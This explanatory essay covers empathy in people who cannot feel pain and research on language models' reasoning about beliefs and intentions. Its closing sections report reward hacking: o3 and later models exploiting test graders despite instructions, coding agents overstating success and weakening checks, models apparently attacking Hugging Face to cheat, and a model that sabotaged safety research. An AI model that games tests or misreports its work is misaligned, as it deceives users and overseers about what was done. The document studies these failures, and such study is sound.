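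Both groups also filled in a questionnaire about how readily they feel what others feel, and their average scores were similar. Patients with higher empathy scores saw more pain in both the faces and the accidents, but in the comparison group the scores did not predict the ratings. Perhaps people who have felt pain can recognize it from the sight of a bad fall, while patients have to make an effort to imagine what the victim is going through. More empathic patients may also have paid closer attention to other people's injuries throughout their lives. With only 12 patients, though, the size of the relationship is very uncertain.

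In 2009, Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned 13 patients who cannot feel pain and 13 other people while showing them bodily injuries and faces in pain. Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain*, reports that the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, two areas involved in feeling pain, became active in both groups. The researchers had expected a weaker response in the patients. They concluded that activity in these areas, which also respond to grief and to being left out, may reflect how upsetting a scene is. The volunteers were told to imagine how the person felt, according to *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009), so the patients might have responded less without this instruction.

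The groups did differ in other ways. In people who could feel pain, more activity in these areas went with more physical arousal, but in the patients it did not. Patients with higher empathy scores had more activity in areas near the brain's midline that help people take someone else's perspective. This fits the idea that they were working out what the other person felt without a bodily response to rely on. A lifetime without pain may also have changed how their brains developed, as *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* points out.

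That objection doesn't apply to experiments that briefly change how much pain typical people feel. In the hypnosis study, making people less sensitive to pain also weakened their brains' response to pain in others. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Different Effects of Firsthand Pain and Nonpain Electrical Stimulation*, gave 26 volunteers either painful or painless electrical stimulation and then showed them pictures of hands. Those who had just been in pain reported more empathy for people in pain.

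### Recognising a feeling and judging its strength

People who have never felt pain can therefore recognise it in others, but may underestimate how bad it is when they can't see the person's face or hear a cry. A bystander who knows that falling off a ladder hurts, but thinks it hurts only a little, may not call an ambulance.

There is less evidence for actions than for pain that missing experience changes how strongly people judge a situation. Missing experience seems to matter most when people have little visual information. People born without arms can recognize that someone is playing the violin and often infer what an actor has in mind, but they do worse when they can see only a few moving dots.

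Everyone in these studies had a body, goals and other kinds of feelings. The man who eats with his feet knows what it is to want food and reach for it. People who can't feel a burn can still grieve or feel left out, and Jarrett suggests that the patients may have drawn on this emotional pain to understand physical pain. They had also grown up among people who winced, cried and told them what hurt. The results therefore count against the claim that people must have had an experience themselves to understand it in someone else, but the studies don't test whether a person who had never had a goal could recognise one.

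## How language models do on tests of belief and intention

A text-only model learns from text written by people with goals, though it has never reached for a cup or had an itch. Someone who hates a new kettle writes a different review from someone who loves it, so a model that can infer the reviewer's opinion will predict the next word better.

Andreas (2022) turns this into a general argument in *Language Models as Agent Models*. A writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and chooses words to do it. The training text contains only the words, but the beliefs and intentions helped to cause them. Training a model to predict the words should therefore push it towards internal states that represent what the writer believes and is trying to do.

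Andreas tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia with three kinds of author. The first kind believes one set of statements, the second believes another, and the third believes everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article lists ten statements by a single author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. Halfway through a new article, a probe could identify the kind of author from the network's internal activity with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the state typical of the first kind of author, it generated that author's statements 89% of the time.

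Radford and colleagues had found something similar with real text in 2017, when they trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. After training, the value of a single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Setting that unit's value high or low made the network write praise or complaints, respectively.

This partly answers Bender and Koller, who argued that nobody can learn the relation between words and intentions from the words alone, because a learner can sometimes infer a hidden cause from its effects. But liking a kettle is a very simple attitude, and the encyclopedia's writers had no aims beyond listing what they believed. Andreas also points out that a model trained on many people's writing has no single set of beliefs of its own, but can imitate one author after another.

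The training text also contains the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that the classic false-belief stories are all over the internet, together with the right answers. A model trained on fifty accounts of Sally and her marble could give the correct answer without working it out.

### Tea or soup

Suppose you see someone fill a kettle. You might infer that she wants tea, and Bayes' rule says how confident you should be:

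$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal})\times P(\text{goal}).$$

The last term is the prior, which is how likely each goal was before she did anything. It might be 0.7 for tea and 0.3 for soup. The other term on the right is the likelihood, which is how probable her action would be if she had that goal. People who want tea nearly always fill the kettle, so the likelihood for tea might be 0.8. People who want soup mostly reach for a pan, so the likelihood for soup might be 0.2. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.56 for tea and 0.06 for soup. Dividing 0.56 by the total, 0.62, gives a probability of about 0.90 for tea.

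If she then takes out a stock cube, the probability that she is making soup rises from 0.10 to about 0.73. This assumes that the probability of taking one out is 0.02 for someone making tea and 0.5 for someone making soup.

Researchers get the likelihoods by assuming that people pursue their goals fairly efficiently. In a common version, the probability of an action $a$ is proportional to $e^{-\beta C(a)}$, where $C(a)$ is the length of the shortest route to the goal that starts with that action, and $\beta$ is how efficient the person is. If $\beta$ is 1 and the choice is between a route of two steps and a route of three, the person has about a 73% chance of taking the shorter one. A program called a planner finds the routes. Researchers call the method inverse planning because it works backwards from actions to goals. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*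 (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) extended it to people who plan only a few steps ahead, so that it could infer their goals even when they failed to reach them.

The remaining difficulty is the prior, because a person in a kitchen could have any number of goals and no program can check them all. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, suggest that people use familiar patterns to think of a few likely goals, then reason about plans to rule out the bad ones. They tested this with a game in which players watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess the word. If "i" goes on top of "n" and "k", "pink" is a natural guess. But if "t" then goes on top of "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because someone spelling it would not cover the letter they needed next.

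One program used statistics about which letters follow which to propose words, and a planner to filter them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its guesses overlapped with those of 100 people by 0.33 to 0.36. This was slightly better than letter statistics alone, which scored 0.30 to 0.32, and a planner that considered every possible word, which scored 0.31.

A language model captures far more patterns than a table of letters does. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025), Ying, Truong and colleagues, again including Zhi-Xuan, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash read a description of a scene and write down its rules and the goals someone in it might have. The system initially treated these goals as equally likely, so Gemini's output determined which goals the prior included, but not their probabilities. A planner did the remaining reasoning. In scenes such as a player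 collecting keys to reach a gem, the combined system's judgements were closer to people's than those of much larger models that answered directly, including OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed the planner and had Gemini reason from the same written rules, its judgements matched people's much less closely.

Other systems use the language model for different steps. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), it proposes 20 hypotheses about what someone prefers and estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), it lists what else the person could have done, since a choice reveals little unless the alternatives are known. The system in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) also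 uses what people say. Its language model estimates how likely a person would be to make a given request under each possible plan, which helps when the request is vague, such as "Could you pass that?"

These systems suggest that text is a good source of knowledge about what people tend to want and how they try to get it. They are weaker evidence about how well a language model can reason from that knowledge unaided, because a planner does much of the reasoning.

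Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *CEMIR vs. FISER*, tested language models without a planner. In each of 400 household scenes, a person does a few things and then makes an unclear request, and the model must work out what she wants. The researchers tried two kinds of help with four models, the largest of which was GPT-5. One was a prompt that made the model reason about the person's goal first. The other added a written description and a computer-generated picture of each step. Neither was reliably better than the other in any of 16 comparisons. The model's capability and the clarity of the request mattered more. The pictures were made from the text, so they added no new information, and the result doesn't show whether a real view of the scene would help.

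### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

The argument over whether language models have a theory of mind began in earnest in 2023. The psychologist Michal Kosinski tested models on 40 false-belief tasks, newly written so that no model could have memorised them. The assistant who wrote the tasks didn't know the purpose of the study. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-old children do.

Tomer Ullman replied by making small changes to such tasks. In one classic story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it was chocolate. He concluded that the model was probably matching patterns.

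In 2024, Strachan and colleagues gave models a set of established tests, and GPT-4 did as well as people on false beliefs and better on irony. But Keller and Eisenmann (2026), who review the dispute in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that many of those tests were probably in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on a set of tests that other researchers wrote from scratch.

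Pi and colleagues later found that many of the errors models made on Ullman's versions disappeared when the story stated that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. The models had apparently missed this fact about seeing, and their understanding of belief may have been fine. Keller and Eisenmann suggest that models miss it because they learn only from language and have never seen a transparent bag. That can't be the full explanation, since Kelli, who was born blind, knew that putting an object in her pocket would stop her mother from seeing it. The familiar story about a misleading label may also have been so common in the training text that one unusual word had little effect on the models' answers.

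Other researchers wrote a program that searched for stories on which models fail. On the stories it found, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% and that of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, to 0%. The program picked the stories for their difficulty, so these figures show that it was easy to make the models fail, but not how often they fail in ordinary use. Adults also sometimes fail altered versions of these tests.

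### From who saw what to who believes what

Working out that someone holds a false belief takes two steps. The reader has to notice that Sally was out of the room when the marble moved, and then conclude that she still thinks it is in the basket. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, tested eight models, including GPT-4o, on each step separately. They used stories in which people move objects, and conversations that people join and leave.

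The models were good at the first step, identifying who had perceived a given sentence. On average, they were right 78% of the time in the stories and 93% in the conversations. The researchers then gave them a correct list of who had perceived what and asked about beliefs. This should have made the questions easy, but the models still did much worse on false beliefs than on true ones, and in most cases hardly better than without the list.

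Removing every sentence about events the character had not perceived, then asking the question again, did help. The remaining text no longer included the marble's real location, so the model had nothing to ignore. This suggests that the models' main difficulty was ignoring information the character did not have. Young children who point to the box when asked where Sally will look may have the same difficulty.

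Even a fairly small language model can manage the second step, working out what someone believes from what they saw. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tested models on very short stories. For example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna do it. The model must say what colour Carol thinks the cup is. The order of events varied, so that a model couldn't succeed by repeating the last colour. Three models with about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) failed, while three with about 7 billion succeeded whatever the order. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no mistakes. The models in the earlier study may therefore have been able to work out beliefs from what people saw, but not reliably in longer stories with more people.

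### Mouldy crisps

Mary picks up a tube of mouldy crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till. Does she know the crisps are mouldy? Will she pay for them or report the mould? If she pays, was that reasonable?

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on these three kinds of question, using 1,147 two-sentence stories. AI models wrote the stories, and the researchers kept only those that all three human judges approved. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", which might prompt a model to consider a character's point of view. A later version of the study covers 21 models, some of which appear below. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

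| Model | What the person knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Nearly all the recent models correctly answered that Mary doesn't know about the mould in the crisps. But GPT-5 got more than a third of the predictions about behaviour wrong, and most of the judgements about whether behaviour was reasonable. GPT-4o scored 15% on the judgements, which is far too low to come from guessing. It consistently judged people as if they had the information it had been given. The wording may explain some of the wrong judgements, since a model could take "reasonable" to mean that buying mouldy crisps is a good idea, but it wouldn't explain the wrong predictions.

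Asking a model to think step by step helped only a little, and one of GPT-4o's answers shows why. In the test story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox to a community garden. GPT-4o's answer discussed at length how dangerous the snake was and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control, without taking into account that the neighbour couldn't see the snake.

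Reminding a model of its own answer to the first question worked much better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% for predicting behaviour and from 25% to 84% for judging it. GPT-4o also improved, but still got most of the judgements wrong. So models often have the information they need but don't use it unless the question directs them to it. The same was true of abstract words, which models could rate for feeling when asked but seldom associated with feeling unprompted.

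Deaf children who learned to sign late showed roughly the opposite pattern. They were better at explaining actions based on mistaken beliefs than at answering the standard questions. They had little access to conversation about beliefs, but they had spent years among people who acted on them. A language model has learned almost entirely from language.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, compared how well three open models answer questions about knowledge and about behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the knowledge questions correctly but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions. A reminder raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%, and a little extra training on a worked example raised it to 69.7%. Showing the model the worked example in its prompt, without training, raised its accuracy in predicting behaviour to 66.0% but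 lowered its accuracy in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%.

The gap between recognising a mental state and reasoning from it depends heavily on the test. On another set of stories, the three models' scores on the two tasks differed by at most 8.5 points, and on a third set one model did better on the task that looks harder. Results vary even on the same stories. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 28 points higher at judging behaviour when tested by Gu and colleagues than when tested by Saxena and colleagues, presumably because they asked the questions differently. With this much variation, differences of a few points between models probably mean little.

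Doing well on tests of belief and intention doesn't seem to depend on images. DeepSeek-R1 learned from text alone, and it did better on both of the harder questions than GPT-5, which also takes images.

### Tests through action

A test can also measure how well a model tracks other people's beliefs by having it act on them. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a text game in which people enter and leave a room while others move things between a bag, a box and a basket. At the end, somebody has to say what is in one of the containers, and a right answer wins a point for that person's team. Before that, the model can tell someone something, ask someone something, or pass. Telling or asking takes away half a point, so the model should tell a teammate what is in the bag only if the teammate doesn't already know.

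Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 on a game. When they had to choose immediately, models from before mid-2025 did no better than chance, while the newest ones matched people at judging what a teammate knew or believed and whether a player was on their side. When models could write out their reasoning first, the best were close to perfect. The comparison group was only ten people, all from online groups interested in AI alignment, so their results show that people can play the game but are weak evidence of how well people in general would do.

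Another result suggests that the models were keeping track of beliefs. Adding irrelevant events to the story made little difference to models that answered immediately, but adding more changes in who knew what made them perform worse.

Even the newest models failed one part of the game unless they could reason in writing. If the model's own character had left the room while others stayed behind, the model should have asked, because something might have changed, but it usually didn't. People found this part no harder than the rest. It may be hard for a system that learns by reading because the model has to allow for events that the text leaves out, while the other parts depend on events that the text describes.

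Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the usual test by giving models a set of beliefs to create in characters, such as Liam believing that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. The model had to send characters in and out of rooms and move objects so that each character saw the right things, without talking to any of them. Some tasks required one character to have a false belief about another's belief.

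GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human volunteers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 did worse. The comparison is a little uneven, because people dragged pictures around a screen while the models typed commands. GPT-5's success depended more on the setting, such as a hospital or a wedding, than people's did. Both people and models were better at giving characters true beliefs than false ones.

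GPT-5 can arrange for Liam to be wrong about Ava, yet it often predicts that a shopper will report mould she can't see. This is most likely because Slater and colleagues told it which beliefs to aim for, whereas the supermarket story doesn't indicate that Mary's beliefs matter.

In a game from *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), two players must choose the same word without communicating. Suppose one is a gardener and the other a chef, and the words are "spade", "oven", "herb" and "time". If each knows the other's job, both should choose "herb". If only the gardener knows the other's job, and both know this, the gardener should choose "oven", because the chef has no reason to think of gardening. If neither knows, "time" is the best choice because it is unrelated to either job.

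Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models, each playing against a copy of itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two situations. When only one player knew the other's job, most of the other models chose it in only 20% to 30% of games, often because the player who knew more didn't account for the other knowing less. When neither player knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly unless the prompt told it to consider the other player's knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word lists, which may partly explain its lead. The researchers didn't test people, so it isn't clear how many people would choose "time".

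Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play two games against a computer opponent that adapted to them. In one, the player is an employee who decides each day whether to work or shirk, and the opponent is an employer who decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 earned much less, but it caught up when prompted to predict the employer's choice before making its own. In the other game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 did better than people. A player could do well in either game by spotting patterns in the opponent's moves, so these results are stronger evidence of strategic skill than of understanding minds.

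Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or early 2026, and companies have since released better ones, so the failures are weak evidence of what language models can't do. The successes are more informative because some were on tasks whose answers no model could have read online.

### Beliefs, photographs and copied variables

A model that answers correctly about Sally might have memorised the story, or it might have used a mechanism for thinking about minds or something more general. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked inside the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to find out which.

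The tests use three kinds of problem with the same structure. In the first, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off, and the owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would she go to find it? In the second, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. Where does the photograph show it? In the third, a short computer program makes a list, copies it, and then changes the original. What does the copy contain? In all three, there is a record of an earlier state that is now out of date. Each problem also has a version in which the record is up to date, because Alice watches the truck move, the photographer takes the picture after the move, or the program creates a second name for the same list instead of a copy.

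The researchers wanted to know which parts of the model detect that a record is out of date. They concentrated on its 1,920 attention heads, small components that pick out earlier words and pass on information from them. They ran the model on two stories and replaced one head's output in the second story with its output from the first. If the model's answer changed, that head was carrying information the answer depended on.

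The two stories have to be chosen so that they have the same right answer. Suppose that in the first story the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane without Alice seeing, and in the second it moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she watches. The right answer to both is Elm Avenue, so swapping a head that only carries the answer will change nothing. But swapping a head that carries the information "her belief is out of date" should push the model towards Juniper Lane, the truck's old position in the second story.

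Scoring every head this way gives a list of 1,920 scores for each kind of problem. The lists were very similar. The scores for beliefs correlated at 0.87 with those for code and 0.76 with those for photographs. The heads that mattered most were in the middle-to-late layers, and a largely separate group in later layers retrieved the answer itself.

In a second experiment, the researchers measured how the activity of 22 of these heads differed between outdated and up-to-date photographs, then added that difference while the model read about Alice. The photograph difference shifted the model's answers about her belief slightly more than the difference from belief stories did, and the difference from code had about three-quarters of the effect. The effects were smaller for other transfers between tasks. For example, the difference from code had only 23% of the usual effect on questions about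 photographs.

Steele and colleagues also found a mechanism that isn't specific to belief in three other open models. When a model processes a story in which Anna believes a red cup is blue, it stores both colours without marking which is believed and which is real. When the model is then asked about the cup, a separate part of its activity selects which colour to report. Replacing a stored colour changed answers about reality as much as answers about belief.

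These findings make simple memorisation unlikely, since a model that had only learned the Sally story by heart would not be expected to use the same heads for Python code. It is less clear whether they are evidence against understanding. A photograph has no point of view, so a model that handles Alice's belief the same way as a photograph may only be looking up an old value. In people, by contrast, a brain region near the right ear responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs.

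But someone can use a general ability and still understand the particular case. People use the same arithmetic for money and for apples, and nobody concludes that they don't understand money. Thinking of a belief as a kind of picture can even help, as the thought-bubble lessons for deaf children suggest. The question about the truck only requires keeping an old record separate from the current facts, so it isn't surprising that a model solves it with a mechanism that does this.

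Unlike a photograph, a belief affects what a person does and feels. If Alice wants tacos and wrongly thinks the truck is on Elm Avenue, she will drive there and be annoyed when she arrives. The mouldy crisps test captures this difference better than the food truck test, and models do worse on it. One possible explanation is that the general mechanism is enough to say what Mary knows but doesn't connect it to what she will do. Nobody has tested this, and it doesn't fit well with how much a simple reminder helps.

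Sahin and colleagues found no machinery specific to beliefs in the model, but they don't claim that it has none. They studied only three story templates, mainly in one model, and didn't test how it infers what people want. That would be a useful next experiment, because photographs and copied lists can be out of date, as beliefs can, but they don't have desires.

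## Models that represent what a user wants and do not act on it

Language models can often report that a shopper doesn't know her crisps are mouldy and still fail to use this when predicting what she will do. Similarly, they can represent what a user wants and not act on it. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has built a birdhouse. He may want congratulations or criticism. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether models distinguish between these wishes and whether their replies reflect the difference.

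### Proud of the birdhouse

Kwon wrote pairs of messages about 60 things a person might make. Both messages in a pair ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the opening showed what the sender wanted. In one version, the sender was proud of his work and didn't usually share it, and in the other he asked the model to be blunt about the flaws.

Kwon trained a probe to distinguish the two kinds of message using the model's internal activity just before it began to reply. Both kinds ended with the same words about the birdhouse, so the probe could succeed only if the model had carried forward some information from the opening.

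That information might have only reflected particular words, such as "proud" or "blunt". Kwon therefore wrote eight versions of each opening, trained the probe on seven, and tested it on the eighth. A program that only counted words was right 48% of the time on this test, no better than guessing. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 36 layers, the probe was right 74% of the time at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. The rise suggests that the model infers the user's wish as it processes the message. When Kwon chose openings whose wording revealed the answer, the probe was already right 100% of the time at layer 6.

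The senders who wanted criticism had asked for it, whereas the proud senders hadn't asked for anything, so the probe might only have detected whether a message contained a request. Kwon rewrote the proud messages to include a request, such as a plea to just celebrate. The probe still scored 90% to 100% on the four models tested, compared with 69% for counting words.

In Kwon's harder test, the sender did not state the wish. A sender who says that the birdhouse is a present for his mother probably wants it admired, and one who is putting it in his portfolio probably wants it checked. Across six models, the probe was right 87% to 95% of the time. This evidence is weaker, because counting words was right 65% of the time and because presents for mothers are a warmer subject than portfolios. To check whether the probe was detecting the wish or just the warmth, Kwon trained a probe on warm messages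 and tested it on neutral ones. It was right 83% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The probe also scored 99% on stated wishes in the base versions of these two models, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. They must have learned the distinction from ordinary writing, as one would expect from Andreas's argument about writers and their intentions.

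### From the wish to the reply

Qwen2.5-3B did not always use the information it had. When senders wanted only recognition, the model refrained from offering feedback 65% of the time. A program scored the replies by searching for phrases that offer feedback. Kwon and two other people then labelled 60 replies without knowing which came from the unaltered model, and the program's labels matched the majority label 88% of the time.

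Kwon next tested whether strengthening the information would change the reply. A probe of this kind works by finding a direction in the model's internal activity along which the two kinds of message differ. Kwon added a push in that direction at one layer while the model was writing:

$$h' = h + c\,m\,v,$$

where $h$ is the activity at that layer, $v$ is the direction (a vector of length 1), $m$ is the typical size of the activity, and $c$ is the strength of the push. With $c$ at 0.5, the model respected the wish for recognition 82% of the time, and with $c$ at 1 it did so 98% of the time. At 1.5 it stopped making sense.

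The probe was already perfect at layer 24, but intervening there had almost no effect, while intervening at layer 28 worked every time. One interpretation is that the model represents what the user wants before it computes how to respond. Kwon cautions that the same delay may occur for information that models do use.

The table shows how often each of the six models respected a wish for recognition.

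| Model | Unaltered | With the push |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The probe detected the user's wish perfectly in all six models, but only the first three clearly failed to act on it. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Phi-3.5-mini is one of the smallest. The largest model Kwon tested, with 32 billion parameters, followed the wish 78% of the time.

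The push also made the models give less feedback to people who had asked for blunt criticism, which makes the result harder to interpret. The share of these people who got feedback fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12% in the two smaller Qwen models, and from 68% to 42% in Llama. Kwon argues that the push doesn't simply suppress feedback, because its direction is almost at right angles to the one that best separates replies with feedback from replies without it. But a model that had begun to act on what each sender wanted would have kept criticising the birdhouses of people who asked for criticism. The experiment shows that something close to the represented wish can influence the reply, but it doesn't show that a stronger signal is all the model needs to act on that wish.

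Kwon is a single independent researcher, and the main contrast is narrow. A second contrast, between people who want to vent and people who want a solution, gave similar results on Qwen2.5-3B. With a third, between wanting support and wanting help, the probe was right 71% to 86% of the time, but steering the model in the probe's direction worked no better than steering it in a random one. Kwon knows of no earlier study that looked for a sender's goal inside a model in this way. The closest independent support is Gu and colleagues' work on the mouldy crisps, which measured only models' answers.

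The failure is also mild, since many people who are proud of a birdhouse wouldn't mind an offer of feedback. Kwon doesn't claim that withholding feedback is always right.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Programmers usually check code with automatic tests. If a test has a flaw that lets bad code pass, a model can exploit it instead of writing code that works. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes many cases that METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, found while testing OpenAI's o3 and other models. METR had tried the tasks on people beforehand to make sure the instructions were clear.

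After one such case, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 consistently answered that its exploit was what the user wanted. But where o3 answered "no", ignorance of the user's wishes can't easily explain its behaviour. That distinguishes o3 from earlier programs, such as one that had no concept of a race and learned to play a boat-racing game by circling for points instead of finishing.

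An early version of o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7% of its runs on one large collection of tasks. It did so in every run on one task from another collection, in which models could read the scoring program. People were paid more for higher scores on the same tasks, but METR knows of only one who did anything similar.

METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat, running one task 20 times with each of five sets of instructions. Rogero (2026) reproduces the results in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

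| Added to the instructions | Runs in which o3 planned an exploit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Scientists will use the result in research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

With 20 runs each, most of these differences could easily be chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping o3.

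The answer "no" is not conclusive, because METR asked about the user's intention after the model had acted. The question may lead a model to consider something that played no part in its plan, just as a reminder about what Mary knew improved predictions of what she would do. METR also suggests that models may treat some tests as games in which finding an unusual solution is part of the challenge. Rogero cites a study by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

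Some evidence also comes from before the exploit. OpenAI gave METR samples of the reasoning o3 wrote before answering, and in the flagged cases o3 had reasoned about the exploits much as it later described them. Rogero also quotes reasoning from OpenAI models in training. One passage ends "Let's hack," so the model that wrote it had at least classified what it was about to do as hacking.

Christiano's apple-buying assistant was still aligned because it only had its facts wrong. A model that has the facts can't be excused on those grounds, but it might still have failed to use them, as people do when they forget a friend's allergy while cooking. One way to tell such a lapse from a lack of trying is to state the wish plainly and see whether behaviour changes. When Kwon's instructions to Qwen2.5-3B spelled out what the sender wanted, the model respected the wish 93% of the time. When METR told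 o3 not to cheat, it mostly went on planning to cheat. By this test, the birdhouse replies look more like a lapse and o3's exploits more like a failure to try, though the models differ and the tasks are very different. The wording of the instruction also matters, because a vague suggestion to consider what the person was looking for lowered Qwen2.5-3B's rate to 45%.

### The figures for 2026

Newer models do this too, according to the evaluations Rogero collects. In early 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried some form of reward hacking in about 80% of its attempts at certain programming tasks. In June, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR didn't consider the resulting scores a reliable measure of what the model could do.

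Also in June, the coding company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to fix real software bugs. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Opus had found an existing fix instead of working one out. This is weaker evidence of acting against a user's wishes, because a programmer who uses a published fix at work has done what the employer wanted. Using one counts as cheating here only because the exercise was meant to measure ability.

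Transluce, a research group, examined records of people using coding agents for their own work. It found that agents commonly claimed more success than they had achieved and commonly weakened the checks on what they did. It classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe. These cases matter more than the benchmark results because someone was relying on the agent. The most serious incident, however, began with a test. OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tasks they had been set.

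Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's models. ImpossibleBench found the same trend, except among Anthropic's models. SpecBench found that more capable models cheat less often. Cheating rates depend heavily on the task, so the trend may too. Some models that behave well on standard tasks cheat on harder versions.

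In its progress report for June 2026, METR (2026) grades incidents partly by how far an agent *knowingly* went beyond what the user intended, and partly by what it did to hide this. The first criterion requires judging what the agent had understood as well as what it did.

### What training rewards

Pretraining favours representing what people mean, because this helps a model predict what they write. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, a grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic test. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that unless developers design these tasks carefully, models may learn solutions that earn a high reward but that nobody intended.

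A small calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that a model makes an honest attempt at a programming task 95% of the time and exploits the test 5% of the time. Honest attempts pass 20% of the time, and exploits pass 90% of the time. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, developers keep the attempts that passed and train the model to produce more like them. If $p_k$ is the share of attempts that are exploits after $k$ rounds, then

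$$\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}=\left(\frac{0.9}{0.2}\right)^{k}\times\frac{0.05}{0.95}.$$

Exploits make up 19% of attempts after one round, 52% after two and 83% after three. Real training is more gradual, and honest attempts would also get better at passing, which would slow the change. The formula doesn't include the user's intention, so training affects two models equally if they pass equally often, even if one represents that intention perfectly and the other doesn't represent it at all. If a test caught every exploit, the 0.9 would become 0 and exploits would disappear after one round.

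OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested this more directly. As Rogero describes it, they trained versions of o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grader would reward. When the two conflicted, the models strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and this tendency grew over the course of o3's original training. This is better evidence than the exploits alone, because the test separates what people want from what scores well.

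Graders can also reward things that no one intended. Earlier in 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins frequently. OpenAI traced this to a grader meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, which happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The unwanted offers of feedback in Kwon's study might have a similar origin if the people who rated assistants' answers tended to prefer ones with suggestions, but Kwon didn't test this.

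Developers also train models to follow instructions and behave well in conversation. METR suspects that this training carries over poorly to programming tests, which look more like the settings in which models learned to get high scores. Anthropic's experience supports this suspicion. After one of its models learned to reward hack, it also became more deceptive and sabotaged safety research. Training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

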